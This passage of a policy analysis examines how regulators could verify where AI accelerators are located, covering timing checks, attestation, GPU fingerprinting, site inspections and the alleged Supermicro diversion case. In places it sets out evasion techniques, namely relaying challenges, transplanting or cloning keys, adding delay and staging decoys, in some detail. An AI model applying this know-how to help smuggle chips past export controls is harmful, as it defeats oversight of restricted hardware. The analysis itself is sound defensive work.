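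They propose counting late replies instead. The server would flag a chip only after nine of its last 1,000 replies were late, which should happen to an honest chip about once in a million such periods. When they applied this rule to the simulated replies from the fast network, it caught all 20 chips that relayed over 100 kilometres, after a median of 374 checks, or about 16 days at one check an hour. It caught 14 of 20 at 50 kilometres. They had set the time limit using the same simulated data, so these results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. Still, repeated checks can detect a relay that is too short for a single check to detect.

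Rajaraman and colleagues measure *T*ₘᵢₙ on honest chips, but a determined owner may be able to answer faster than any honest customer. Suppose ordinary server software takes three milliseconds to pass a challenge to the GPU. An owner who cuts this to almost nothing gains enough time to hide another 300 kilometres of fibre. A cautious regulator would base the limit on the fastest possible installation, so some ordinary installations would fail.

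### Short borders

The distances in the table are Brass and Aarne's approximate figures, except for Shenzhen. The last column uses the 2.6 milliseconds from the fast 5G simulation.

| Declared site and actual site | Distance | Least added delay in fibre | Least added delay in a vacuum | Could 2.6 ms of slack hide a fibre relay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms | Yes |
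| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms | Just too short |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms | No |
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms | No |

If an accelerator is registered in Gdansk, Poland, but works in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the same coast, each reply takes only a millisecond longer. Ordinary variations in network and software delays can easily hide that difference.

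Owners can also add delay on purpose. Brass and Aarne cite experiments from 2010 in which attackers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that extra delay enlarges the area where a chip might be, which itself looks suspicious. That is a good safeguard for Singapore, where the delay would have to be large before the area included China, but a poor one for Gdansk, where a small delay would make the area cover both sides of the border.

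The result also depends on whether the regulator asks if the accelerator could be in Gdansk or if the reply rules out Kaliningrad. A slow reply passes the first test, because it could come from almost anywhere. It fails the second, so the owner gains nothing by adding delay under that test.

Private fibre shortens the delay instead, which matters if the regulator estimates distances from ordinary traffic. In the method IAPS describes, landmark servers measure the delays between one another, then use these to estimate how far away a chip could be. This is more precise than relying on the physical limit alone, but a chip with an unusually fast line may appear closer than it is.

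Cost won't prevent this. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a fibre line between Gdansk and Kaliningrad would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure is only about $23 a month for each of 5,000 accelerators. A regulator near a border should therefore assume that the owner has the fastest line physics allows.

Landmark servers very close to the declared site would narrow the gap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* indicates the precision possible on the public Internet. Faruk and Taylan Alpay used 169 volunteer measuring stations around the world to place a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. They discarded one station whose registered position was clearly wrong, because its reply time was physically impossible from there. The round trip to the nearest reliable station took 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was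 no more than 79 kilometres from that station. They placed a V100, an older GPU with fewer stations nearby, within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

Forty-four kilometres would be enough to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad, but these measurements used ordinary network replies without signatures. They located whichever machine answered at an Internet address, and that machine could have been a decoy. The Alpays acknowledge that a relay defeats network timing when timing is used alone, and add a fingerprint of the GPU's silicon, although a slow fingerprint test can also leave time for a relay. With signed replies, a server in Gdansk would have to reject any reply that took longer than about 0.7 milliseconds plus the chip's fastest signing time. Few ordinary data-centre connections could reliably meet that limit, so the regulator would probably have to visit most sites this close to a border.

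### Checks without a clock

Most attestation has no time limit, because a cloud customer doesn't mind waiting half a second for the answer. Without one, relaying works from any distance. In 2025 security researchers showed that a machine could present another machine's GPU attestations as its own.

One response is to make several pieces of evidence depend on the same machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine a statement from the server's CPU, which Intel vouches for, with one from its TPM, which the cloud provider vouches for. They are concerned about an operator who runs a protected virtual machine on a server at home while forwarding the TPM's part of the check to an honest server in a cloud data centre. On a rented physical server, their defence works roughly as follows:

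1. The server's TPM records measurements of the software that starts beneath the virtual machine.
2. A software TPM on the server gets its own signing key, which it can use only if those measurements are correct.
3. The virtual machine puts a digest of the matching public key into the statement that the CPU signs.
4. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and receives statements from the CPU and the software TPM.
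5. The verifier confirms that both statements answer this challenge and describe the same software, and that the provider has certified the TPM as one of its own.

An operator who relays the TPM's statement from another server can now be caught, because the CPU's statement specifies a different key. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud and proved that it resists relaying by an operator who controls all the software on the host.

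Sakurai gets a similar result without a TPM. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of the server's CPU. The verifier checks the CPU's attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. A statement relayed from another CPU has the wrong identifier. In tests on Intel servers, the extra check took about five milliseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a statement from a TPM. TEE Anchor covers CPUs from several manufacturers, and the organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a server.

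*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret that belongs to one machine. Two protected programs on the same Intel server can derive the same key from its hardware, while a program on another server gets a different key, so relayed evidence fails the check. A GPU and its host could perhaps share a secret in a similar way, but the check would still pass if the owner moved them together, as it would with accelerators that check their neighbours.

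These designs detect evidence from a different machine, but none of them measures distance, so they don't detect a smuggler who moves the original machine and relays its evidence. In TEE Anchor, for instance, the CPU's identifier would still match its certificate after the server left Singapore, unless the organisation revoked the certificate.

Like Sakurai, Rezabek and colleagues exclude an attacker with physical access to the protected machines. They assume that a cloud provider won't tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. They have good reason to exclude physical attacks. They report that researchers have attacked the link between a CPU and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and Sakurai explains that this kind of attack can expose an Intel CPU's attestation keys.

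These assumptions are reasonable when the provider is Google and the suspect is one of its tenants, but in export control the suspect owns the data center. A front company in Singapore could certify its own accelerators and put them on a ship the next day.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, relies less on the owner's word. Several independent organisations jointly keep a register of CPU identifiers and physical locations. Before adding a machine, they may require a member to see it in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority has to approve the entry. Sakurai considers the expense of these steps a drawback. They would be worth the expense to a regulator, because the evidence comes from someone other than the owner, though a visit only establishes where the machine was that day.

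## Identity measured from the compute silicon

A hardware fingerprint depends on the compute die because small manufacturing differences make some parts of one chip slightly faster than the same parts of another. Moving the key holder or copying the key is therefore not enough to reproduce the fingerprint. To pass a fingerprint test, a decoy in Singapore would need the registered die or something that behaves just like it.

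Engineers call a circuit that works this way a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It takes a challenge and returns a response that depends on random variations in manufacturing. Designers add many PUFs to chips as dedicated circuits, but the proposals for AI chips would measure the same effect in circuits that a GPU already has, so they need no new hardware.

There is good evidence that such a measurement belongs to the processor and not to the rest of the machine. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed that a website could recognise a visitor's computer from tiny speed differences inside its GPU. When they swapped the hard drives of two identical desktop computers, their software still told the machines apart by their processors. They then put the drives back and swapped only the processors, which had GPUs built in, and each identity moved with its processor. They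 swapped only one pair, but the result supports using fingerprints against transplanting.

### Threads racing for a counter

Tee and Happel would use fingerprints in place of keys, in two phases. Registration takes place before the sale and verification after it:

1. The registrar picks a set of random numbers, called seeds, runs the test on each chip with every seed, and stores the results.
2. After the sale, a landmark server sends the chip one of those seeds and starts a clock.
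3. The chip runs the test with that seed and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares the answer with the stored fingerprint and checks how long it took.

The seed serves as the challenge, so it must be unpredictable and come from a set too large for the owner to work through before moving the chip. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, and one GPU would need almost 400 years to run them all at the speed of the current test.

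The server, however, can only use seeds that the registrar ran before the sale. Hourly checks for five years would use up 43,800 seeds. Running each seed once would take about 35 hours per GPU, and running each eight times, as Tee and Happel did, would take almost 12 days. Less frequent checks would make this manageable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask owners for location checks periodically, and weekly checks would need only 260 seeds over five years.

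The list of seeds must also stay secret, because an owner who stole it could run all 43,800 seeds on the genuine GPU in a day and a half, save the answers on a laptop in Singapore, and ship the GPU elsewhere. The regulator keeps the list on its own server, which is much safer than keeping a secret inside hardware that the customer owns.

A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, each of which runs many sequences of instructions called threads. An H200, a data-centre GPU from the same generation as the H100, has 132 SMs. In the test, threads on different SMs race to add one to the same counter in memory. The counter accepts one addition at a time, and each thread gets back the number that was there before its own addition. The thread that gets zero arrived first. The order of arrival varies from one GPU to another, so the list of numbers can serve as a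 fingerprint.

The method comes from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025), another study of how websites might track people. Tee and Happel changed it to get a clearer signal. They warm the GPU up before the race, let only one thread from each SM compete at a time, and repeat the race over many rounds, resynchronizing the whole GPU at intervals. The seed determines which thread runs in each round and how long it waits before trying. They arrived at this version by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret. It works, but there is no theory for predicting how much two chips should differ or how hard one would be to imitate.

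To test it, they rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran two seeds ten times on each, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers. Eight of the ten runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They matched each check with the closest registered fingerprint for the same seed. This picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and every time when they used whichever of the two check runs gave the closer match. In a separate run of 16 seeds on eight GPUs, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

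That result is encouraging, but the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs goes down to 98.5% accuracy, which would mean 75 mistakes each time a regulator checked 5,000 accelerators. The experiment was also easier than a real check because it looked for the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, which always produces one of them, even if the answer came from a GPU outside the list. A landmark server has to decide whether an answer is close enough to one particular record, so it needs a cut-off. Runs on the same GPU were usually much more alike than runs on different GPUs, but they occasionally varied a lot, so a strict cut-off would reject some answers from the correct GPU.

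### Which model, and which chip

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk and Taylan Alpay, is about a customer who rents a cloud GPU and wants to know that it is the right one. The customer's program measures how long each SM takes to read from memory. One SM at a time performs a chain of reads, each of which has to finish before the next can start. Data takes longer to reach some SMs than others, so repeating this for different regions of memory produces a map of delays. The program then condenses the map into a short summary, called a certificate, with digests that would reveal any later alteration. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

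The map was very steady, with a typical SM's reading varying by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. The Alpays also report 100% accuracy in telling separate dies apart, but this result isn't equivalent to Tee and Happel's, because the Alpays compared one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The two products have 170 and 188 SMs, so counting the SMs would have told them apart. The Alpays removed the effect of overall speed before comparing the maps, which makes the test more demanding than a count, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. For that they rely on earlier research.

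A regulator could still make good use of a test that identifies a GPU's model. The Alpays found that an older V100 has a single pool of fast memory. In an H200, the SMs form two groups of 66, and a read that crosses to the other group's side takes 31 cycles longer. The two-die B200 has two groups of 74 and a penalty of 30 cycles. A decoy containing a cheaper GPU would have trouble reproducing these patterns. On a B200, the pattern would also confirm that both dies are present, which a signature from its single identity might not. But all H200s share the same broad pattern, so an owner with 5,000 of them could use any one in place of another without a model test detecting the substitution.

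The map's steadiness becomes a problem when the owner controls the software. If the correct answer looks the same every week, a decoy could probably replay an old recording with a little noise added. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this.

The certificate also covers location. In one test, a rented server in Sofia timed replies from 30 known points on the Internet. The tightest measurement placed it only within 3,168 kilometres of one of those points. This ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik. The test that used 169 volunteer stations to place a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site ruled out all 11.

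However, the stations timed ordinary network replies, while the GPU measured its memory delays in a separate job. One digest covering both results shows that nobody changed the records afterwards, but not that the same machine produced them.

The Alpays argue that the fingerprint stops an owner from cheating by relaying, because a proxy can't reproduce the registered GPU's map. It would catch an owner who had a different GPU in Singapore take the test. But if the registered GPU is in Shenzhen, the decoy in Singapore could answer the network stations itself, forward the memory test to Shenzhen, and pass both checks. To prevent this, the fingerprint has to be part of the timed reply, as it is in Tee and Happel's proposal.

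### A task that needs a real GPU

Another approach ignores the differences between chips and asks for a calculation that only a powerful GPU could finish in time. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, built such a test for the A100. They wanted to protect a customer from malicious software on the machine, without relying on a key in the hardware that somebody might extract. It works as follows:

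1. A trusted program on the server's main processor sends the GPU a random challenge for each SM.
2. The GPU calculates a checksum, a number that depends on the challenges and on every part of the test program's own code.
3. The calculation keeps all the SMs busy, so that tampering with the code produces either a wrong answer or a late one.
4. The trusted program calculates the same checksum itself and compares the two.

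The timing was precise enough to reveal very small changes to the program. Runs took 0.494 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's loop, even the fastest run exceeded the limit.

The fourth step is the useful one for location checks. The main processor took 21.6 seconds on an AMD server, about 44 times as long as the GPU, and 102 seconds on an Intel server. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Ivanov and colleagues focused on making the GPU version fast. Still, a security chip in a decoy, or a laptop with a copied key, would be very unlikely to finish in half a second, so a correct answer in that time is good evidence that a real GPU did the work.

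A correct answer doesn't show which GPU produced it. Every working A100 gives the same answer to the same challenge, since otherwise the verifier couldn't know what to expect. At half a second per check, one GPU could complete about 7,000 checks an hour and so stand in for a whole data centre. To prevent this, the landmark server would have to challenge all 5,000 of the owner's accelerators at once, so that the owner needed roughly 5,000 GPUs to answer. That would take away most of the profit in smuggling, unless the owner could fill the racks in Singapore with cheaper hardware. SAGE's calculation mostly uses ordinary whole-number arithmetic, which gaming cards also do quickly. A version for export control would therefore need a task that depends on whatever makes the restricted chips valuable, such as their fast memory.

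SAGE also makes assumptions that don't hold here. Its verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and trusts the hardware. To counter an attacker who forwards the challenge to a GPU elsewhere, Ivanov and colleagues shorten the calculation until the network delay exceeds the timing tolerance. By their figures, an average run finishes 2.3 milliseconds before the limit, enough time to relay the challenge over about 230 kilometres of fibre. That leaves the attacker little room, but only if the distant GPU is no faster than the expected one. A newer model that ran the same program 10% faster would save 49 milliseconds, enough for 4,900 kilometres.

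### A long test and a short distance

The distance formula subtracts the time the chip needs to produce its answer. A fingerprint run that always took exactly 2.9 seconds would therefore not affect the measurement, but a 1% variation would leave the server unable to account for 29 milliseconds of the reply. That is enough to hide a relay through about 2,900 kilometres of fibre, which could reach Shenzhen from Singapore. The accelerator in Shenzhen could run the test on its own silicon, return a perfect fingerprint through the decoy, and still be on time.

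Tee and Happel recognise the danger and list a consistent run time among the requirements for a good test. They don't report how much their own run times varied, so the 1% is only an illustration. The table shows how far away a relayed accelerator could be for tests of different lengths.

| What the server times | Length | Relay hidden by 1% variation | Relay hidden by 0.1% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
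| Two of Tee and Happel's runs, timed together | 5.8 s | 5,800 km | 580 km |
| One of Tee and Happel's runs | 2.9 s | 2,900 km | 290 km |
| One full memory map by the Alpays' method | 2.5 s | 2,500 km | 250 km |
| One SAGE checksum | 0.49 s | 490 km | 49 km |
| An invented test of 29 ms | 0.029 s | 29 km | 3 km |

Careful programming let SAGE set its time limit a little under 0.5% above the average. A fingerprint run with the same relative tolerance would leave a relay about 13 milliseconds, enough for a round trip over 1,300 kilometres of fibre. That would catch most relays from Shenzhen to Singapore but miss one from Qingdao to Seoul.

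A server can average out random variation in run times by comparing the mean of a hundred checks with the chip's known normal average, and a steady extra delay of 26 milliseconds will stand out. But Tee and Happel point out that an owner might rewrite the test to run more efficiently or overclock the GPU, which means running it above its intended speed. Making the whole test 1% faster takes 29 milliseconds off each check, which is enough to offset the delay, so averaging won't reveal it. Overclocking might also change the order in which the threads reach the counter, which would spoil the fingerprint and help the regulator, but Tee and Happel did not test this.

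Using a key as well as a fingerprint might solve the problem. *CPU-Auth* (2026), which proposes a way to fingerprint ordinary processors, describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated component that protects a key, but cheaper and easier to use on a large scale. That seems to be a reason to use both. The server could time a quick signature to establish the location, then ask for a fingerprint, without a strict time limit, to establish which die is there.

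An owner could pass the two tests from different cities. A decoy in Singapore with a transplanted key holder or a cloned key would give the quick signature, then forward the fingerprint test to Shenzhen. An owner who could not move or copy the key would fail, because the signature would arrive late. The combination therefore protects against this attack only as well as the key does. A long fingerprint test on its own can stop a bare key holder or a copied key from answering alone, but it leaves the owner enough time to pass by relaying.

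A more promising idea would be to split the timed test into short rounds, as distance-bounding protocols do. For example, the server could send 100 seeds, each for a 29-millisecond test, and release each new seed only after receiving the previous answer. A nearby chip would still finish in about three seconds, but a relay to Shenzhen would add at least 26 milliseconds to every round, almost doubling the total. To hide that delay, an owner would have to run the test nearly ten times as fast, instead of 1% faster. Each round might be too noisy to identify a GPU, but the server could judge all 100 answers together. An experiment could settle fairly quickly whether such short rounds retain enough of the chip's pattern. The warm-up might be an obstacle if the GPU had to repeat it for every round.

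### Large fleets, old chips and good imitations

Tee and Happel say that their method needs testing on more GPUs and more seeds. Twenty-four GPUs make 276 pairs that a test might confuse, while 5,000 make about 12.5 million. In the study that introduced the counter race, Hohentanner and colleagues identified the right device 70% of the time from a pool of 500. They worked through a web browser, so a regulator, who would have much more control over the GPU, should do better. Laor and colleagues had similar limits, and their accuracy depended heavily on the hardware, reaching 95.8% for ten computers with the same Nvidia card but no more than 63.7% for 23 computers with one kind of Intel graphics.

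Repeating Tee and Happel's 20 runs on each of 5,000 H200s would take only about 80 GPU-hours. It would be harder to persuade a cloud company to lend that many GPUs of one model, preferably including some that left the factory together, since those may be the most alike. The study should report how often, at a given cut-off, one GPU passes as another and how often a GPU is not recognized as itself.

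The same chips would then need testing again after some wear. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and ageing as causes of wrong bits in a PUF's response. The existing evidence on GPUs covers short periods. The Alpays' stability run lasted six hours, and when Laor and colleagues followed 21 computers for 24 days, accuracy fell slightly in one of the two browsers they used. More encouragingly, Hohentanner and colleagues' accuracy stayed stable under various conditions in a test with more than two million fingerprints. But an accelerator may spend five years in hot racks after being shipped, and Tee and Happel don't yet know whether their fingerprints would survive transport, restarts or changes of temperature.

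They suggest correcting for predictable changes or registering each chip under several conditions. Registering at four temperatures would take roughly four times as long as registering at one. A laboratory could learn much of what it needs by measuring a few hundred GPUs, shipping some, running others hot for several months, and then measuring them all again. It should also install new drivers and firmware between measurements, because an update that changed how the GPU schedules its threads could alter every fingerprint at once.

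Imitation is the hardest danger to test for. An owner who has the GPU for a while before shipping it can run the test about 30,000 times a day, on any seeds it likes, and use the results to train a model that predicts the answer to a new seed. Earlier PUFs have failed this way. *Time-bounded Authentication of FPGAs* reports that researchers found a simple version of one well-known design, which compares the delays along two paths, vulnerable to modelling. The GPU race is far more complicated, but a forger's prediction only has to fall within the tolerance that the server allows for noise. Loosening that tolerance so that old chips still pass also makes forgery easier.

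Majzoobi and Koushanfar identify FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange, by how fast they answer. They measure the delays in each chip's building blocks and publish them, so that a verifier can calculate the right answer to any challenge. Others can then simulate the chip too, but the genuine chip answers faster than any simulation could. *SIMPL Systems* proposes the same principle as a physical counterpart of public-key cryptography, in which the chip's description is the public key and the chip is the private key. For location checks, this would remove the need for a secret and limited list of seeds. But nobody outside Nvidia could easily write such a description for an H200, and 2.9 seconds gives a simulation a lot of time.

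Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who has learned to imitate some of them might still fail another. This would help, but the registrar would have to run every test on every chip before the sale, because a test invented afterward would have no registered results to compare with. The registrar would also have to keep the unused tests secret.

The most informative experiment would be a contest between two teams. The first team would register an H200 and hand it over with the full test program. The second would have a month to study the chip, then return it and try to answer new seeds within the time limit, using software or a different H200. Success would show that an owner can copy the fingerprint as information, so a decoy in Singapore could use it without anyone having opened the accelerator. Failure would be weak evidence of security, since a state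 could spend years on the same problem.

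## What physical inspection adds

An inspector in the data centre can look for the compute die itself, while a landmark server provides only indirect evidence that the die is there. But a dishonest owner can also prepare for an inspection, and the best-documented attempt to do so did not involve keys or timing.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Supermicro, which builds AI servers in California, confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three had ties to the company. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Steven Chang worked in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe the third man, Willy Sun, as an outside broker and "fixer".

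The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user. The company then allegedly had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

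Prosecutors allege that the defendants gave the buyer something to show auditors by staging thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and some of those were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

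According to the same summary, Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered. Avellar and Grunewald add that the indictment alleges one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). One of them, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the three charges that prosecutors announced in March. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and an investigation led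 by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026).

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang, and no trial has yet tested the details about the replicas. The strongest public evidence for those details is surveillance camera stills that the Justice Department says show Sun and the other broker working on the boxes. The department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it fooled the Commerce officer.

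### A sticker in place of a key

The scheme that prosecutors describe is transplanting with a printed identity. The serial number served as the identity key and the replica as the decoy, while the working GPUs were in China. If somebody printed new stickers instead of moving the original ones, the scheme was closer to cloning. The published allegations don't establish where the stickers came from, but the difference hardly matters for a label, which can be moved with a hair dryer or copied with a printer.

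The replicas didn't work, so they couldn't have signed a reply to a challenge. An inspector could have exposed them by choosing a box, having the server inside plugged in and sending each of its GPUs a challenge. To pass, the owner would have needed working decoys that could answer as the missing GPUs. The GPUs in the case were H100s, H200s and B200s. If their keys are on the compute die, as Nvidia says of the H100, the owner would have had to extract thousands of keys or relay thousands of challenges.

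A landmark server would also have received no answer from the warehouse, but an owner can explain that silence by saying that the servers are in storage. A registry could therefore set a date by which each accelerator must answer for the first time. After that date, an inspector could insist on switching on a few of the boxed servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and few warehouses have the wiring to run many at once, but the inspector could test them one after another.

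If the allegations are true, they also show that a covert adversary will put in the effort to build thousands of replicas. The builders apparently copied only the appearance because they expected the auditors to look at boxes and labels. Smugglers who expected a cryptographic check would presumably prepare for that instead.

### Attestation during the visit

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should compare the credentials of the company's representatives with names submitted in advance, examine stickers for signs of tampering, and physically probe the equipment to see whether it works. They also suggest a stronger check that is slower and more expensive, in which inspectors screen chips by serial number and then have a powered-on chip attest to its identity.

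This check would have defeated the replicas, but it sets no time limit for the answer, so a distant chip can give it. Suppose an inspector at the data centre in Singapore picks a server that the owner has filled with old graphics cards. Its fans spin, its lights are on, and it passes any simple test of whether it works. She sends a challenge through the server's own software, which relays it to the registered accelerator near Shenzhen, and a valid signature comes back a fraction of a second later. Because she is standing next to the machine, she has even less reason to suspect that the answer came from elsewhere.

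A direct connection removes most of this opening. The inspector could take the GPU out and put it in a server she brought, or unplug the network cables from the owner's server and start it from her own drive. In her own server, nothing between her and the GPU belongs to the owner. Moving the GPU is easy if it is on an ordinary plug-in card. But many data-centre GPUs are modules that share a large board with seven others, so she would need a matching server, which is heavy and expensive.

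Local timing can catch anything the direct connection misses, such as a radio hidden in a decoy. It also helps when the owner won't let the inspector remove parts. Signals take negligible time to travel over a few metres of cable, so nearly all of the delay is the chip's computing time. If that time varied by half a millisecond, the variation could hide a relay of at most about 50 kilometres. An inspector in Gdansk could therefore rule out an accelerator in Kaliningrad, which would be hard to do with a landmark server on an ordinary connection. She could also repeat the challenge hundreds of times in one visit and use the fastest reply.

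Neither measure helps if a transplanted key holder or a copy of the key does the signing, because both are in the room and can answer at once. The inspector therefore has to see real computing work. She could generate two random grids of whole numbers on the spot, each with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, and ask for their product. An H100 can do the roughly 250 trillion operations in well under a second, while a laptop's main processor would need minutes. She can check the result without an H100 of her own by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers, as the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s. This check takes less than a ten-thousandth of the work here and almost certainly exposes a wrong answer. The task should also fill most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so that a fast gaming card can't pass.

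As with the SAGE checksum, one genuine H100 in a back room could do the computation for every server, so the inspector should test her whole sample at once or test each GPU in her own machine. A decoy that combined a copied key with a real H100 would pass, but that H100 would still be in Singapore, so building the decoy would not have helped the owner smuggle anything.

### Calling a chip in

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a central registry and require the owner to ship that chip for inspection within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late chip, a missing one or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a visit from an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose lending the owner a replacement from a reserve stock while the chip is away, and starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand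 and Malaysia.

The owner can't stage anything in advance, because nobody outside BIS knows which chip will be chosen next. Embassy staff can also examine the chip for as long as they like, with no one from the company present. But a sticker can be moved to another GPU as easily as to another server, so staff should test the chip as well as read its label. They need a suitable server to switch the chip on, send it a challenge and give it some work. Using their own equipment also connects them directly to the chip, which an inspector at the owner's site has to arrange.

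Avellar and Grunewald say that the short deadline helps to confirm that the chip was already in the country. This seems too optimistic for Singapore, because a direct flight from Shenzhen takes about four hours. An owner could remove the GPU, fly it in and still meet a 24-hour deadline. They suggest requiring owners to use a major shipping company, to make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place, but the owner could hand over the parcel in Singapore. It would be better for the shipping company to collect the chip from its registered address within two or three hours of the request, which is reasonable in a city the size of Singapore. Even this might fail in Gdansk, which is close to Kaliningrad, though whoever carried the chip would have to get through a guarded border.

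The owner can therefore easily evade one request, but to evade fifty on the same morning, they would have to pull fifty GPUs out of working machines in Shenzhen and get them all past customs within hours.

### What a camera can and cannot show

Inspecting by video avoids travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras that BIS or an auditor can watch remotely, and live tours in which an employee carries a camera wherever the auditor asks. Their safeguards against synthetic footage include unscripted requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just read out, and cameras that sign their footage with their own keys. Each fixed camera should also be in view of another, so that tampering with any of them is recorded.

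A camera with its own key has the same weakness as an accelerator with one. Its signature shows which camera took the pictures, not where it was. An owner could take the approved camera to Shenzhen and film the real accelerators there, with their real serial numbers, while an employee follows the auditor's every instruction. The feed would be live and contain nothing synthetic. Avellar and Grunewald want the footage to include signed location data, but an owner can spoof a camera's GPS receiver as easily as a chip's. Measuring the delay helps little, because live video already lags by a good fraction of a second and the detour adds only 26 milliseconds. Views of the street outside are harder to fake, as long as the auditor sees the whole walk from there to the racks without a break.

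Fixed cameras are more useful for recording what happens between visits. The stills in the Super Micro case show the alleged preparations for an inspection. An inspector who arrived on the appointed day would have missed those preparations.

The table compares the methods when an owner in Singapore has used one of the three attacks.

| Check | Transplanting | Cloning | Relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
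| Visit, reading serial numbers only | Misses a decoy with the right label | Misses a decoy with the right label | Misses a decoy with the right label |
| Visit with a signed reply but no time limit | Misses it, because the moved key holder signs | Misses it, because the copied key signs | Misses it, because the distant chip signs |
| Visit with direct connection, local timing and a computing task | Exposes it, because the decoy can't do the work | Exposes it, because the decoy can't do the work | Exposes it, because the reply is late or never comes |
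| Video visit | May miss it | May miss it | May miss it |
| Return request, with the chip tested on arrival | Exposes it, unless the owner reunites the key holder and the die in time | Exposes it, unless the accelerator gets back in time | Exposes it, unless the accelerator gets back in time |

A request to return an accelerator is hardest to meet for an owner who has transplanted the part that holds its key, because the accelerator has to be reassembled first. A cloned or relayed accelerator is still complete and can be sent back as it is.

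By visiting a site, inspectors can also learn things about it that they couldn't learn from any single chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can learn something even without good records, because a building that obviously can't hold the number of chips its owner bought is a strong sign of a violation.

### How many chips to check

Nobody can test every accelerator this way, and CSET's cost comparison with pings gives regulators a reason to keep visits few. A random sample can still reveal a good deal. If a share *f* of the fleet is missing, one random check picks a chip that is present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks all do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

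1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose the owner of 5,000 accelerators has sent 250 of them, or 5%, to Shenzhen. A regulator who makes 59 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. The same 59 checks would do for 50,000 accelerators with 5% missing, because the chance of detection depends much more on the share missing than on the size of the fleet. A front company that has sent all its chips to China fails the first check, but if an owner has diverted only 1%, 59 checks will probably find nothing missing, and the regulator would need 299 to reach 95%.

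Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the repairs that data centres already carry out. At the replacement rate they cite, 0.45% a year, an owner of 5,000 GPUs replaces about 23 a year. Fifty-nine requests a year to that owner would more than triple the number of GPUs leaving its machines. Their estimate is fair if BIS spreads the requests over a whole country's chips, but then a small smuggler's chips would be only a tiny share of the total, and the smuggler would probably escape detection.

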